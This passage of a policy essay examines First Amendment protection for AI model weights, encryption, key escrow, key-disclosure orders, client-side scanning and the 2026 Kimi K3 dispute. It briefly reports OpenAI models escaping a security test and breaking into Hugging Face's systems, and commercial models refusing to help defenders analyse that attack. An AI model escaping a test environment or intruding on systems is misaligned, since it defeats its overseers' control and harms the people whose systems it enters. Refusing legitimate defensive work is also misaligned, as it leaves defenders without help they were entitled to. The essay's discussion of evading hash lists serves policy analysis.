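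Rozenshtein anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that weights resemble scientific data, which may be protected, but says that people mainly use them to run a model. This is surely true of most downloads, but the Third Circuit's test depends on the particular use. The same weights might be covered when a university publishes them with a paper so that others can check its results, but not when a company releases them as a product. It would be odd to treat identical files differently, but a test based on purpose can have that result.

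### Is a model a tool for speech?

A second argument for protecting weights concerns the text a model produces. An article in the legal-affairs publication Lawfare argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. A court that agreed might apply strict scrutiny. Under this test, which few laws survive, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly designed rule.

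The argument for protection is strongest when a government objects to the views in a model's output. In a 2011 case about a state law restricting the sale of pharmacy data, the Supreme Court assumed that the data might be an ordinary commodity, but still struck down the law because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disagreed with. By the same reasoning, a ban on Chinese models for their political answers would be vulnerable even if weights are not speech. A ban on models that can carry out cyberattacks would be much easier to defend.

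Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends the second kind of law, arguing that it restricts weights because of the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. This argument works well for a model that breaks into computers by itself. It is less convincing if the danger is the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, because what the model does is then hard to separate from the text it produces.

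The legal scholar Salib takes a middle position. He argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But a government can burden human speech indirectly by regulating the tools people use to speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, and courts give these tools weaker protection. On this view, a restriction on weights could fall under the First Amendment even though nobody reads them.

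Rozenshtein similarly concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game even though its object code is not speech, and that people may have a comparable right to use AI models. He doesn't think such a right would help publishers much, because most people use models that run on a company's servers and never need the weights. His argument has looked weaker since June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off two hosted models for all its customers. It also doesn't apply to a hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside company. But a right to use AI models would not necessarily include a right to any particular one, so courts could uphold a ban on a few dangerous models if people could still download many others.

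If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the result would depend heavily on the government's evidence. Test results like those for Kimi K3 could help show that the danger is real. The government would find it harder to show that a ban would reduce the danger if people could download an equally capable model from a foreign website. However, the Sixth Circuit recognised that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, and judges are often reluctant to question the government's judgement on security.

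In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but says that any licensing scheme for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Based on the safeguards discussed in *Bernstein*, these could be a fixed deadline for licensing decisions, quick access to a court, and a requirement that the government prove its case.

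The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic would not have met this standard, although it restricted the use of hosted models, not the publication of weights. Safeguards would slow such decisions and might force officials to reveal secret evidence in court. A deadline could also expire before officials finished testing a model, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. But if a court later decided that weights are speech, it could strike down the whole of a scheme that lacked safeguards, so Vagle's proposal seems sensible even for a government that expects to win in court.

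### What difference does encryption make?

No court has ruled on encrypted weights, so the answers here are reasoning from the cases above.

To someone without the key, an encrypted model conveys only that somebody has posted a file of a certain length. But a sealed letter is still speech even though the postman can't read it, because the writer is communicating with the recipient. A court would probably look at what the sender is giving to the person with the key. Encrypting the weights should therefore neither add nor remove protection.

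Keeping the key private would weaken some of the publisher's arguments. Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their code and learn from it. A developer who posts an encrypted model and gives the key to ten customers is delivering a product, which is much harder to present as a contribution to public debate. If the developer also publishes the key, the public gets everything it would have had without encryption, so these arguments are not weakened.

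People could also post encrypted weights as a protest against controls on AI. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment applies if distributing weights expresses a message, such as opposition to regulation. The government could still win under intermediate scrutiny, because it would be trying to stop people from getting the model, whatever the protesters' message.

A law against distributing particular models need not mention encryption. New Jersey's law on files for 3D-printed guns covers distribution "by any means", so it applies whether or not the file is encrypted. Defense Distributed now sends its files over encrypted connections but still turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. For a similar law on AI models, the main constitutional question would again be whether the weights are speech.

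A rule against sending someone the key would probably be easier to defend. In *Corley*, the court let the government restrict a program because it could unlock DVDs, even though a programmer could also learn something from the code. A key is a random number whose only use is to open the file, so there is even less to learn from it.

A ban on all encrypted uploads would look more like a regulation of conduct than of content, because it would apply to every encrypted file, and officials who can't read the files can't favour some ideas over others. A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny, not strict scrutiny. But the government would still have to justify restricting diaries, journalists' notes and medical records, as well as AI models, to stop a small number of files.

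A ban on only encrypted models would restrict less speech, but officials would need the keys to tell which files it covered, and forcing people to hand those over raises separate legal questions. The government could instead let only approved organisations upload encrypted files, but officials would then be deciding in advance who may communicate privately, which was the problem in *Bernstein*. A hosting platform could adopt the same policy without any First Amendment problem, as long as the government had not forced it to.

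## Can the law make encrypted files readable, or have them scanned first?

A government that can't read an encrypted model can try to get the key, or have somebody check the file before the sender encrypts it. Governments have sought access to keys for more than thirty years, but serious proposals to check files before encryption are only a few years old. Most of these efforts concerned phone calls, messages and photographs. Both methods work best on people who aren't hiding anything, because anyone else can add a layer of encryption that the law doesn't reach. Newer laws in Australia and Britain instead regulate people who host, make or possess certain AI models.

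### A spare key for the police

Under key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a key so that the authorities can get it later. The best-known attempt was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The NSA designed it to encrypt phone calls with 80-bit keys. Each chip also had its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one part of it, and neither part was useful without the other.

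At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new key. The sending chip then transmitted a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field:

32 bits (chip's serial number) + 80 bits (the call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key) + 16 bits (checksum) = 128 bits

The chip encrypted this field with another key that all Clipper chips shared. Police tapping the line could use the shared key to read the serial number, obtain both parts of that chip's permanent key from the agencies, and work out the key to the call. To stop callers from leaving the field out, the receiving chip decrypted a call only if the checksum was correct.

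Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The checksum had only 16 bits, so about one in 65,536 random fields would pass the test. A caller could try random fields on their own chip until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average on Blaze's hardware. The other phone would then decrypt the call normally, but the police would get a meaningless serial number and no usable key. The delay made the trick awkward for phone calls, but not for a file the sender could prepare in advance.

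A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw, but someone could still have encrypted a message with PGP before sending it through a Clipper device. The police would then have recovered only the PGP ciphertext.

Few people bought Clipper products, and the government used the export rules to make escrow more attractive. In 1995 it offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys if an approved agent held copies of the keys. From the end of 1996, companies could export products with key recovery using keys of any length, while those that only promised to develop key recovery got the temporary permission for 56-bit exports.

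Hal Abelson and ten other computer scientists criticised these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They accepted that companies often want a backup key for their own stored files. But the government wanted access to calls as well as files, within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. Such access would require a large organisation with access to a huge number of keys, and one dishonest employee or successful break-in could expose many of them.

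*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson et al., 2015) points out that modern messaging programs delete each key soon after using it, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Escrow would undo this protection by keeping copies of the keys. A company with users in many countries would also have to decide which governments could have them.

Law-enforcement officials have replied that a judge's warrant is worthless if nobody can open the phone it covers, as the FBI director James Comey argued in 2014. In 2019 the US Attorney General, William Barr, added that no product is perfectly secure and that companies already protect the keys they use for software updates. His point about update keys is reasonable, but a company uses its update key much less often than thousands of police forces would use an escrow system. Intruders have also abused built-in access. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders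 used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

Some of these objections are weaker for AI models. The owner of an encrypted model normally keeps the key for as long as the file is useful, and there would be far fewer keys than for phone calls. Publishers who use CryptoTensors, the encrypted model format, can already store their master key on a remote server, which is a private form of escrow. However, each key could be worth a great deal to a thief, and someone hiding a banned model would have no reason to deposit a key, since free encryption software works without a deposited key.

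### Orders to hand over the key

Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which took effect in 2007, lets British investigators order a person to decrypt data. Usually with a judge's permission, they serve a notice that requires the person to provide the readable data or, in some cases, the key. The notice must be proportionate, and investigators must have no other reasonable way to get the data. Someone who refuses can go to prison for up to two years, or up to five if the case involves national security or indecent images of children.

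In 2010 a court sentenced Oliver Drage, a 19-year-old whom police were investigating over child abuse images, to 16 weeks in prison for withholding a 50-character password. Sentencing him did not give the police the password, and a suspect who expects a longer sentence for what is in the files may prefer to stay silent. Some people do forget their passwords. If there is enough evidence to raise doubt about whether the accused still had the key, the prosecution has to prove that they did.

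The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a power for border officers to make travellers unlock a device if the officers reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse images. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the contents with a police database of known images. In voluntary trials, about 20 per cent of people refused. Officers examined 44 devices, of which 70 per cent produced useful intelligence. A third of that intelligence, from only about ten devices, was relevant to child protection, and the officers had probably not chosen the travellers at random.

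The scan detects only images already in the database, so it would miss a new image and presumably also an AI model. Unlocking a phone or laptop doesn't decrypt a file that the owner has encrypted separately. An officer who found the 15 GB model on an unlocked laptop might still have only ciphertext, and would then need a notice for the second key.

A government can also order a company to change its service. In January 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that gives iCloud backups and files end-to-end encryption. The order, which The Washington Post revealed in February, reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain two weeks after the report. It also challenged the order before a tribunal.

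In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. People in Britain who had not already turned the feature on were left with weaker protection than people elsewhere, although Apple said it had never built a back door. None of this would expose a model that its owner had encrypted with other software before putting it in iCloud.

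In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, but courts disagree about whether it lets a person refuse to decrypt a file. The dispute goes back to *Fisher v. United States*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about tax papers. Handing over papers can be testimony, because it confirms that they exist and that the person has them. But if the government already knows these facts, they are a "foregone conclusion" and the person can't refuse on this ground.

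The highest courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey have applied this idea to the password, so a court can order suspects to unlock a device if prosecutors can show that they know it. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Atlanta set a stricter test, requiring the government to show that it already knew with reasonable certainty which files were there. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Indiana have also ruled for suspects. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the Pennsylvania and New Jersey cases, so the answer still depends on where the case is heard.

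This difference could decide a case about an encrypted file called "backup.bin". Prosecutors in Massachusetts would need to prove only that the suspect could open it, while those in Atlanta would also need evidence of what was inside, such as a message in which the suspect offered the banned model and gave the encrypted file's hash.

The constitutional dispute matters less for most encrypted models, because companies own them. The Supreme Court has long held that the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a company can't use it to resist a valid demand for its records. An employee who holds the key for the company probably can't either. Key-disclosure orders are therefore fairly well suited to a hospital or an AI developer with a known address, but they are of little use against an anonymous uploader or a recipient in a country that won't cooperate.

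### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning needs no key because it checks a file on the user's own device while the file is still readable. The most detailed design came from Apple, which announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud.

The phone would first use NeuralHash to reduce each photograph to a 96-bit value. Unlike an ordinary hash, NeuralHash was designed by Apple to give the same value after someone resized or recompressed a picture. The phone would then compare this value with a scrambled list of known images from child-protection organisations in at least two countries. Because the list was scrambled, neither the phone nor its owner could determine whether a photograph had matched.

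The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to every photograph. Apple would be able to open the vouchers only if about 30 photographs matched, thanks to a technique called secret sharing. It works like a line on a graph. One point doesn't determine a line, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but two points do. Similarly, 30 points determine a curve of the form

y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

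If the secret key is a₀ and each matching photograph supplies one point, the key can be recovered from 30 matches, but any fewer reveal nothing about it. Apple's staff would then look at small versions of the matching photographs and report the user if the photographs were in fact abuse images.

The threshold was meant to protect innocent users. Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photographs, but assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photographs would have 0.01 false matches on average, so reaching the threshold of 30 by accident would be almost impossible. But within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. An attacker might use such images to get someone else investigated. Apple replied that this was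 not the final version and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch these images.

Many security researchers and civil-liberties groups opposed the plan, mainly because a government could force Apple to add other kinds of images to the list. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for broader surveillance.

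Abelson and 13 colleagues argue against client-side scanning as a whole in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). A wiretap normally targets a suspect, but client-side scanning would search everyone's device. The list of images to search for would be secret, so users would have to trust that it contained only abuse images. Criminals could study the scanner on their own phones and learn to avoid it, and the scanner would be a new target for hackers.

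Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, disagreed in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They found no reason client-side scanning couldn't be made safe in many situations, although they thought it needed more research. They also argued that critics should compare its risks with the harm to children from doing nothing. Their argument is strongest against the claim that no safe design is possible. They don't fully answer the worry about the list, because that danger comes from future governments, not the design.

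The European Union has debated a similar idea since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to look for abuse images, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2023 the European Parliament took the position that encrypted messages should be exempt. The member states did not agree until November 2025, when they settled on a version that would let companies keep scanning voluntarily but not force them to scan. Parliament and the member states then had to negotiate a common text. The IWF (2026), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, was still urging the EU to act after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

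Client-side scanning would be harder to impose on people who share AI models than on people who share photographs. Apple controls the phone, its operating system and the iCloud software, so most users could not remove a scanner. But people often upload models from rented servers running open-source software, which they can change. A scanner in Hugging Face's upload program would also receive only ciphertext if the user had encrypted the file with another program first.

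### Are models easier to match than photographs?

If a scanner could see the plaintext, looking for banned AI models would be easier in some ways than looking for abuse images. A government might want to ban only a few dozen models, whereas the British police database contains millions of abuse images. Computing an ordinary hash of a 15 GB file takes about half a minute at 500 megabytes a second, and a false match is practically impossible. If the banned models were open-weight, the government could also publish the whole list for anyone to check, which child-protection organisations can't do with abuse images.

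But an ordinary hash misses altered copies, and this is a bigger problem for models than for photographs. A model can be changed more freely because it only has to keep working, not stay recognisable to the human eye. Its user can fine-tune it, quantise it or reorder its internal units. Most home users download a quantised copy anyway, often without any wish to evade a rule.

A scanner could look for related weights instead, as modelDNA does, but there is much less evidence about how often such tools make mistakes. ModelDNA gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. When a test produces no errors in n tries, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3/n:

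3 ÷ 107 ≈ 2.8 per cent

The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 2.8 per cent. A site that gains 4,000 models a day could therefore get up to 112 false alarms a day for each banned model on the list. Apple had measured NeuralHash on 100 million photographs and could require 30 matches before acting, but someone with a banned model might have only one file.

Model fingerprints are also larger than image fingerprints. A NeuralHash value takes up 12 bytes, so a million of them fit in 12 MB. A model fingerprint takes up 1.5 MB, so 10,000 of them would need 15 GB, as much as the model itself. A hosting platform could easily store that much, but it would be inconvenient on a phone.

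Small add-on files called LoRAs are a particularly difficult case. A LoRA contains only the changes that make a general image model do something specific, such as imitate a particular person. It is often smaller than a few hundred megabytes, and a hobbyist can make one in hours. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so a list of banned LoRAs would soon be about as long as a list of photographs. A LoRA is also harder to trace because it doesn't contain the parent model's weights.

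A match is also less informative for a model than for an image. Possessing a known abuse image is a crime in most countries, even if the image has been resized. But a fine-tuned copy of a model that can attack computers might be just as dangerous as the original, or its new owner might have trained it to do nothing but summarise medical records. Matching is therefore most useful for enforcing a ban on a particular company's models, because the enforcer needs to know whether a model descends from a banned one.

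### Proving that a file is not on a list

A sender could prove that a file isn't on a list of banned files while keeping the file secret. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a government hashes every banned model, sorts the hashes from smallest to largest, and publishes the list. If the hashes were 12, 31 and 58, a sender whose file had the hash 40 could show that it wasn't on the list by showing that 40 lies between two neighbouring entries. Real hashes are much longer, but the idea is the same. The sender would have to prove this statement about the ciphertext C:

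"I know a key that decrypts C to a file whose hash lies between two neighbouring entries on the list."

The platform could check the proof using only C and the list. It would not learn the key, the file, the hash or even which two entries the hash lies between. A dishonest sender would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for a banned file.

Only someone who knows the key and the file can make such a proof, so the platform can't make one itself or force an unwilling sender to. It can only refuse files that arrive without one. For a file that is already online, the platform would have to find the owner and ask for a proof.

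The proof would also establish very little about a model. A sender who changed a single weight would get a new hash and could truthfully prove that the altered file wasn't on the list. A sender could also encrypt the banned model twice, so that the "file" in the proof was the inner ciphertext, which isn't on any list. The platform could demand proof that the file was a working model with a low similarity score to every banned one, but the sender might still pass that test by disguising the weights.

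Cost is another obstacle. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022), by Paul Grubbs and colleagues, tested a related system in which users prove to a network operator that an encrypted request isn't for a blocked website. The proofs delayed each request by seconds, and the researchers considered this promising but not yet practical. A request for a website is tiny, while SHA-256 has to process the 15 GB model in 64-byte pieces:

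15,000,000,000 ÷ 64 = 234,375,000 pieces

Proving the calculation for one piece takes very roughly 25,000 elementary steps with standard methods, so the whole file would take about 6 trillion, plus those the sender would need to prove that the decryption was correct. Hash functions designed for such proofs need far fewer steps, but the government would have to use one of them for its list.

Similar proofs may be more useful for checking the people who write the list. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), by Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, presents ways for the operator of a scanning system to prove that named outside groups approved every entry, or that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list, without publishing the list. That would answer part of the objection to Apple's plan, although users would still have to trust the groups.

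### Australia's rules for model platforms

Australia regulates sites like Hugging Face directly. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect in December 2024. Its "model distribution platform" category covers any service that offers machine-learning models as one of its purposes and lets users upload them. The rules apply to foreign companies too, but only to the service they provide to people in Australia.

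The platform's terms of use must require uploaders to have "taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use a model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform becomes aware that an uploader has broken this term, it must enforce the term and, in court, produce evidence of what it did. If it becomes aware that someone has used one of its models to make such material, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model.

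The platform also needs systems that "effectively deter" and "effectively disrupt" attempts to use its service for these purposes. It does not have to use technology such as hash matching unless that is appropriate given the level of risk and the size of the service. Users must be able to report harmful material, including material they say a model on the site has generated. Apart from this reporting requirement, what people make at home with a downloaded model is not part of the platform's service.

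Cloud storage companies have a stricter duty to search for known abuse images, as the table shows.

| Duty | Cloud storage service | Model distribution platform |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and remove known child abuse images | Yes, with an exception for encryption | No |
| Deter and disrupt misuse of the service | Yes | Yes |
| Make uploaders reduce the risk of misuse of their models | No | Yes |
| Give users a way to report material | Yes | Yes |
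| Tell the regulator, on request, what limits its ability to identify material | Yes | No |

A cloud storage company doesn't have to use a scanning system if doing so is "not technically feasible or reasonably practicable". It also doesn't have to create a systemic weakness, or "build a new decryption capability" into an end-to-end encrypted service. It must take appropriate alternative action. The eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) presents these limits as a way to protect privacy while reducing harm.

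This exception applies to the scanning duties, which model platforms don't have. The duty to deter and disrupt misuse has no such exception, so a model platform can't cite a rule that expressly protects encrypted uploads. But the standard doesn't ban them, and demanding every uploader's key would probably go further than "appropriate" requires. A more realistic risk is that the platform ignores repeated complaints about an encrypted model and then has to explain why its systems were effective.

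For cloud storage, "known child sexual abuse material" must include images or video that a recognised organisation has verified. The compulsory search therefore isn't aimed at model files, even readable ones.

Much of the standard depends on what a platform becomes aware of, and encryption makes a platform less likely to learn anything from the file itself. The requirements for the annual report that the regulator can demand allow for this. A model platform has to give the volume of identified illegal material only "where it is technically feasible for the provider to identify such material", but it must also report how many models it found to be in breach of its terms, how it identified them and what it did about them.

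The rules have already had some effect. In November 2025 the eSafety Commissioner announced that, after the regulator raised concerns, Hugging Face had changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk of such misuse. The new terms give the company a clear reason to remove a model once somebody reports it, but they don't make it easier to find an uploader who breaks them in secret.

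### Britain's offence for image generators

Britain has outlawed AI models made for creating child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" these images, or to possess or supply such a thing. Other sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which would easily include a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

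The offence is aimed at people who fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The government's factsheet says it will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. The factsheet also describes an anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse.

A person charged with possession has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was. They also have a defence if somebody sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Hosting companies get broader protection. A host commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was when a user uploaded it, and promptly removes it or blocks access on finding out. This exemption doesn't mention cause to suspect, so a platform with a vague suspicion about an encrypted upload would probably still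 be exempt. Internet providers that only carry the data are exempt too.

The police must prove that the file is an image generator, which would be harder if it is encrypted. They could find a decrypted copy on the suspect's computer, rely on messages about the file, or serve a notice demanding the key. None of these steps requires the hosting platform to read the file.

Testing a suspicious model for this ability is legally risky, because a test that finds it produces an illegal image. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) acknowledged that criminal liability had prevented developers from testing their own models. The government therefore planned to authorise certain developers and charities, such as the IWF, to run these tests. The new offence also has a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate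 crime. A hosting platform that wanted to test uploads routinely would be safer getting official authorisation than relying on that defence.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers decide when most of it takes effect. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, lists the first provisions to take effect, on 29 June, and the offence for image generators is not among them. In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence as "prospective" throughout the United Kingdom, meaning nobody could yet be prosecuted under it.

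## Would enforcing AI controls require restricting encryption?

The Australian and British rules leave encryption alone, so some banned models will probably circulate without anyone noticing. A government that couldn't accept this might think it had to choose between private communication and control over AI. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Some AI models are too dangerous for people to pass around freely.
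2. A ban on such a model works only if the government can stop people from copying it.
3. Nobody can recognise an encrypted copy without the key.
4. The government therefore has to restrict encryption or give up the ban.

The claim about encrypted copies is well supported, at least while the sender keeps the key private. The claim that a ban has to stop copying is much more doubtful. The conclusion also assumes that restricting encryption would let the government find the copies, which is far from obvious.

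### Who draws either conclusion?

No bill, official or scholar seems to have proposed limiting encryption to enforce controls on AI models. Governments have asked for copies of decryption keys and for scanning powers, but for other purposes, mainly intercepting phone calls and detecting child abuse images.

Some people do want to give up on bans. In *America Should Out-Open China*, Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) treat open AI models, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as parts of one fight over whether a lawful technology may exist without a point at which the government can control it. They write for Coin Center, a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, and they want the United States to publish more powerful models. But they don't argue that encrypted copies make a ban unenforceable, and they would presumably oppose even a ban that was easy to enforce.

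*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closer to the four steps. Gomes thinks one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain models that anyone can copy across borders. He proposes moving the control to the chips that run the models, rather than restricting encryption or giving up on control.

So the argument is a useful test of what enforcement needs, but it doesn't describe a known camp in the debate.

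The first step has more support. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping less capable models open and withholding the weights of the most capable ones, because developers can't monitor or update downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that nobody can withdraw every existing copy of a published model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

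In July 2026 the US government came close to restricting models that anyone could download. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of several general rankings and cost much less than its American rivals. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised.

In the days between, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning training its model on the answers of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that Anthropic's Fable 5, the model Moonshot had supposedly copied, came out too late to have had much effect. Even Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted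 that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the restrictions that officials floated:

- export controls on what American companies could buy or use from abroad, which the article calls "puzzling"
- a declaration of national emergency, which would let the President restrict business dealings involving Chinese models
- a ban on Chinese models in government systems
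- warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators
- a duty to disclose the use of Chinese models
- informal pressure, such as summoning companies to hostile congressional hearings

All of these would have applied to companies or government offices that officials could identify, and none would have required anyone to inspect files in transit across a network. Nothing on the list shows that officials worried encryption would defeat these measures.

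American companies objected quickly, since many of them use these models. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter against restrictions. The letter cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products, according to an Atlantic Council article by the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras.

A second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July with signatures from Nvidia, Dell and many others. It conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argued that a ban was the wrong response, because people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. It also pointed out that closed models can fail or be broken into, and that relying on only a few of them means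 a single failure would affect everyone.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed the company among the opponents only days earlier. Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

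Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepts that open weights carry more risk of misuse than closed models, but thinks banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He is more worried that an authoritarian government will train a very powerful model for its own army and police, a danger that is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

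Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disagreed with the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

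Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and several signatories of the July letters sell chips or rent out servers to people who run open ones. But the disagreement about attackers and defenders doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The answer may well differ between computer security, where software companies can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, and biology.

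The Chinese government also had doubts about open models. Uren reported in July that the government was considering export limits, and it published a draft in October. By November, US officials had still not restricted the Chinese developers.

### Does a ban have to stop every copy?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best case for an imperfect ban. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea", but he wants the government to test the most capable models and ban any that fail, including open ones.

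MacCarthy responds to the objection that a ban would bind only people who obey the law. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so bad actors abroad would download them anyway. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun control, and that governments prohibit copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people still break those laws. A ban could reach hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and the American cloud companies that rent out servers. It would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies and users would rarely go.

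Copyright is a closer comparison than guns, because films and models can both be copied with almost no materials or work, while each new gun requires both. Film companies can benefit from copyright law even though some people still share films illegally. Similarly, a ban on models that make sexual images of real people could reduce the number of victims if it made the models hard enough to find that some people gave up.

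MacCarthy overstates his case when he says that people would have to get the weights from a platform or run them on a cloud company's servers. They could also get the weights through a torrent or on a memory card, and run a small model at home. He does recognise that American law can't easily reach offshore companies and data centres, and he proposes co-operation with other countries, above all China, to close that gap.

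Critics also say bans would harm defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Commercial American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because its requests contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. According to Uren, Hugging Face used the model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. It did not have to send the stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside its own systems for the analysis.

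Van Valkenburgh and colleagues argue that this shows safety rules that bind only defenders are "friendly fire". The example is a good one, but it supports the narrower point that Hugging Face needed a capable model that would handle attack code and that it could run privately. A law could exempt security teams from a ban, and Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms access to advanced models. But exemptions take time to arrange, and a company under attack may not have one. The incident also doesn't show whether GLM 5.2 would have failed MacCarthy's tests.

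Gomes also warns that a ban could leave the authorities knowing less than before. Some people who can't get a model openly will turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where nobody checks how they use it. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey covered workplace rules rather than criminal law, and more people would probably obey a ban with real penalties. Still, it suggests that many people will keep using a useful tool if the rule against it is easy to break.

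### When one copy may be too many

An imperfect ban is much less reassuring if a single user could kill millions of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this kind of danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

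In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a metal object and an electric current. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people worldwide. Police who act only after a crime could not protect anyone for long. Bostrom argues that such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines a device worn around the neck that films and records its wearer, while software checks for signs of forbidden activity and alerts an officer.

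An AI model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would resemble a black ball. The policy essay *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* raises this concern, arguing that a lack of technical knowledge has held would-be bioterrorists back and that AI is quickly removing that obstacle. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motivation when it tried to use anthrax in 1993, but it chose the wrong strain.

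Bostrom's argument doesn't lead directly to a restriction on encryption. His imaginary device records people before they encrypt anything, much as client-side scanning would check a file on its owner's phone, so it can send its recordings to the authorities in encrypted form. A government with such a system would not need to ban encryption. Banning encryption alone would still not reveal what people did at home with a model they already had.

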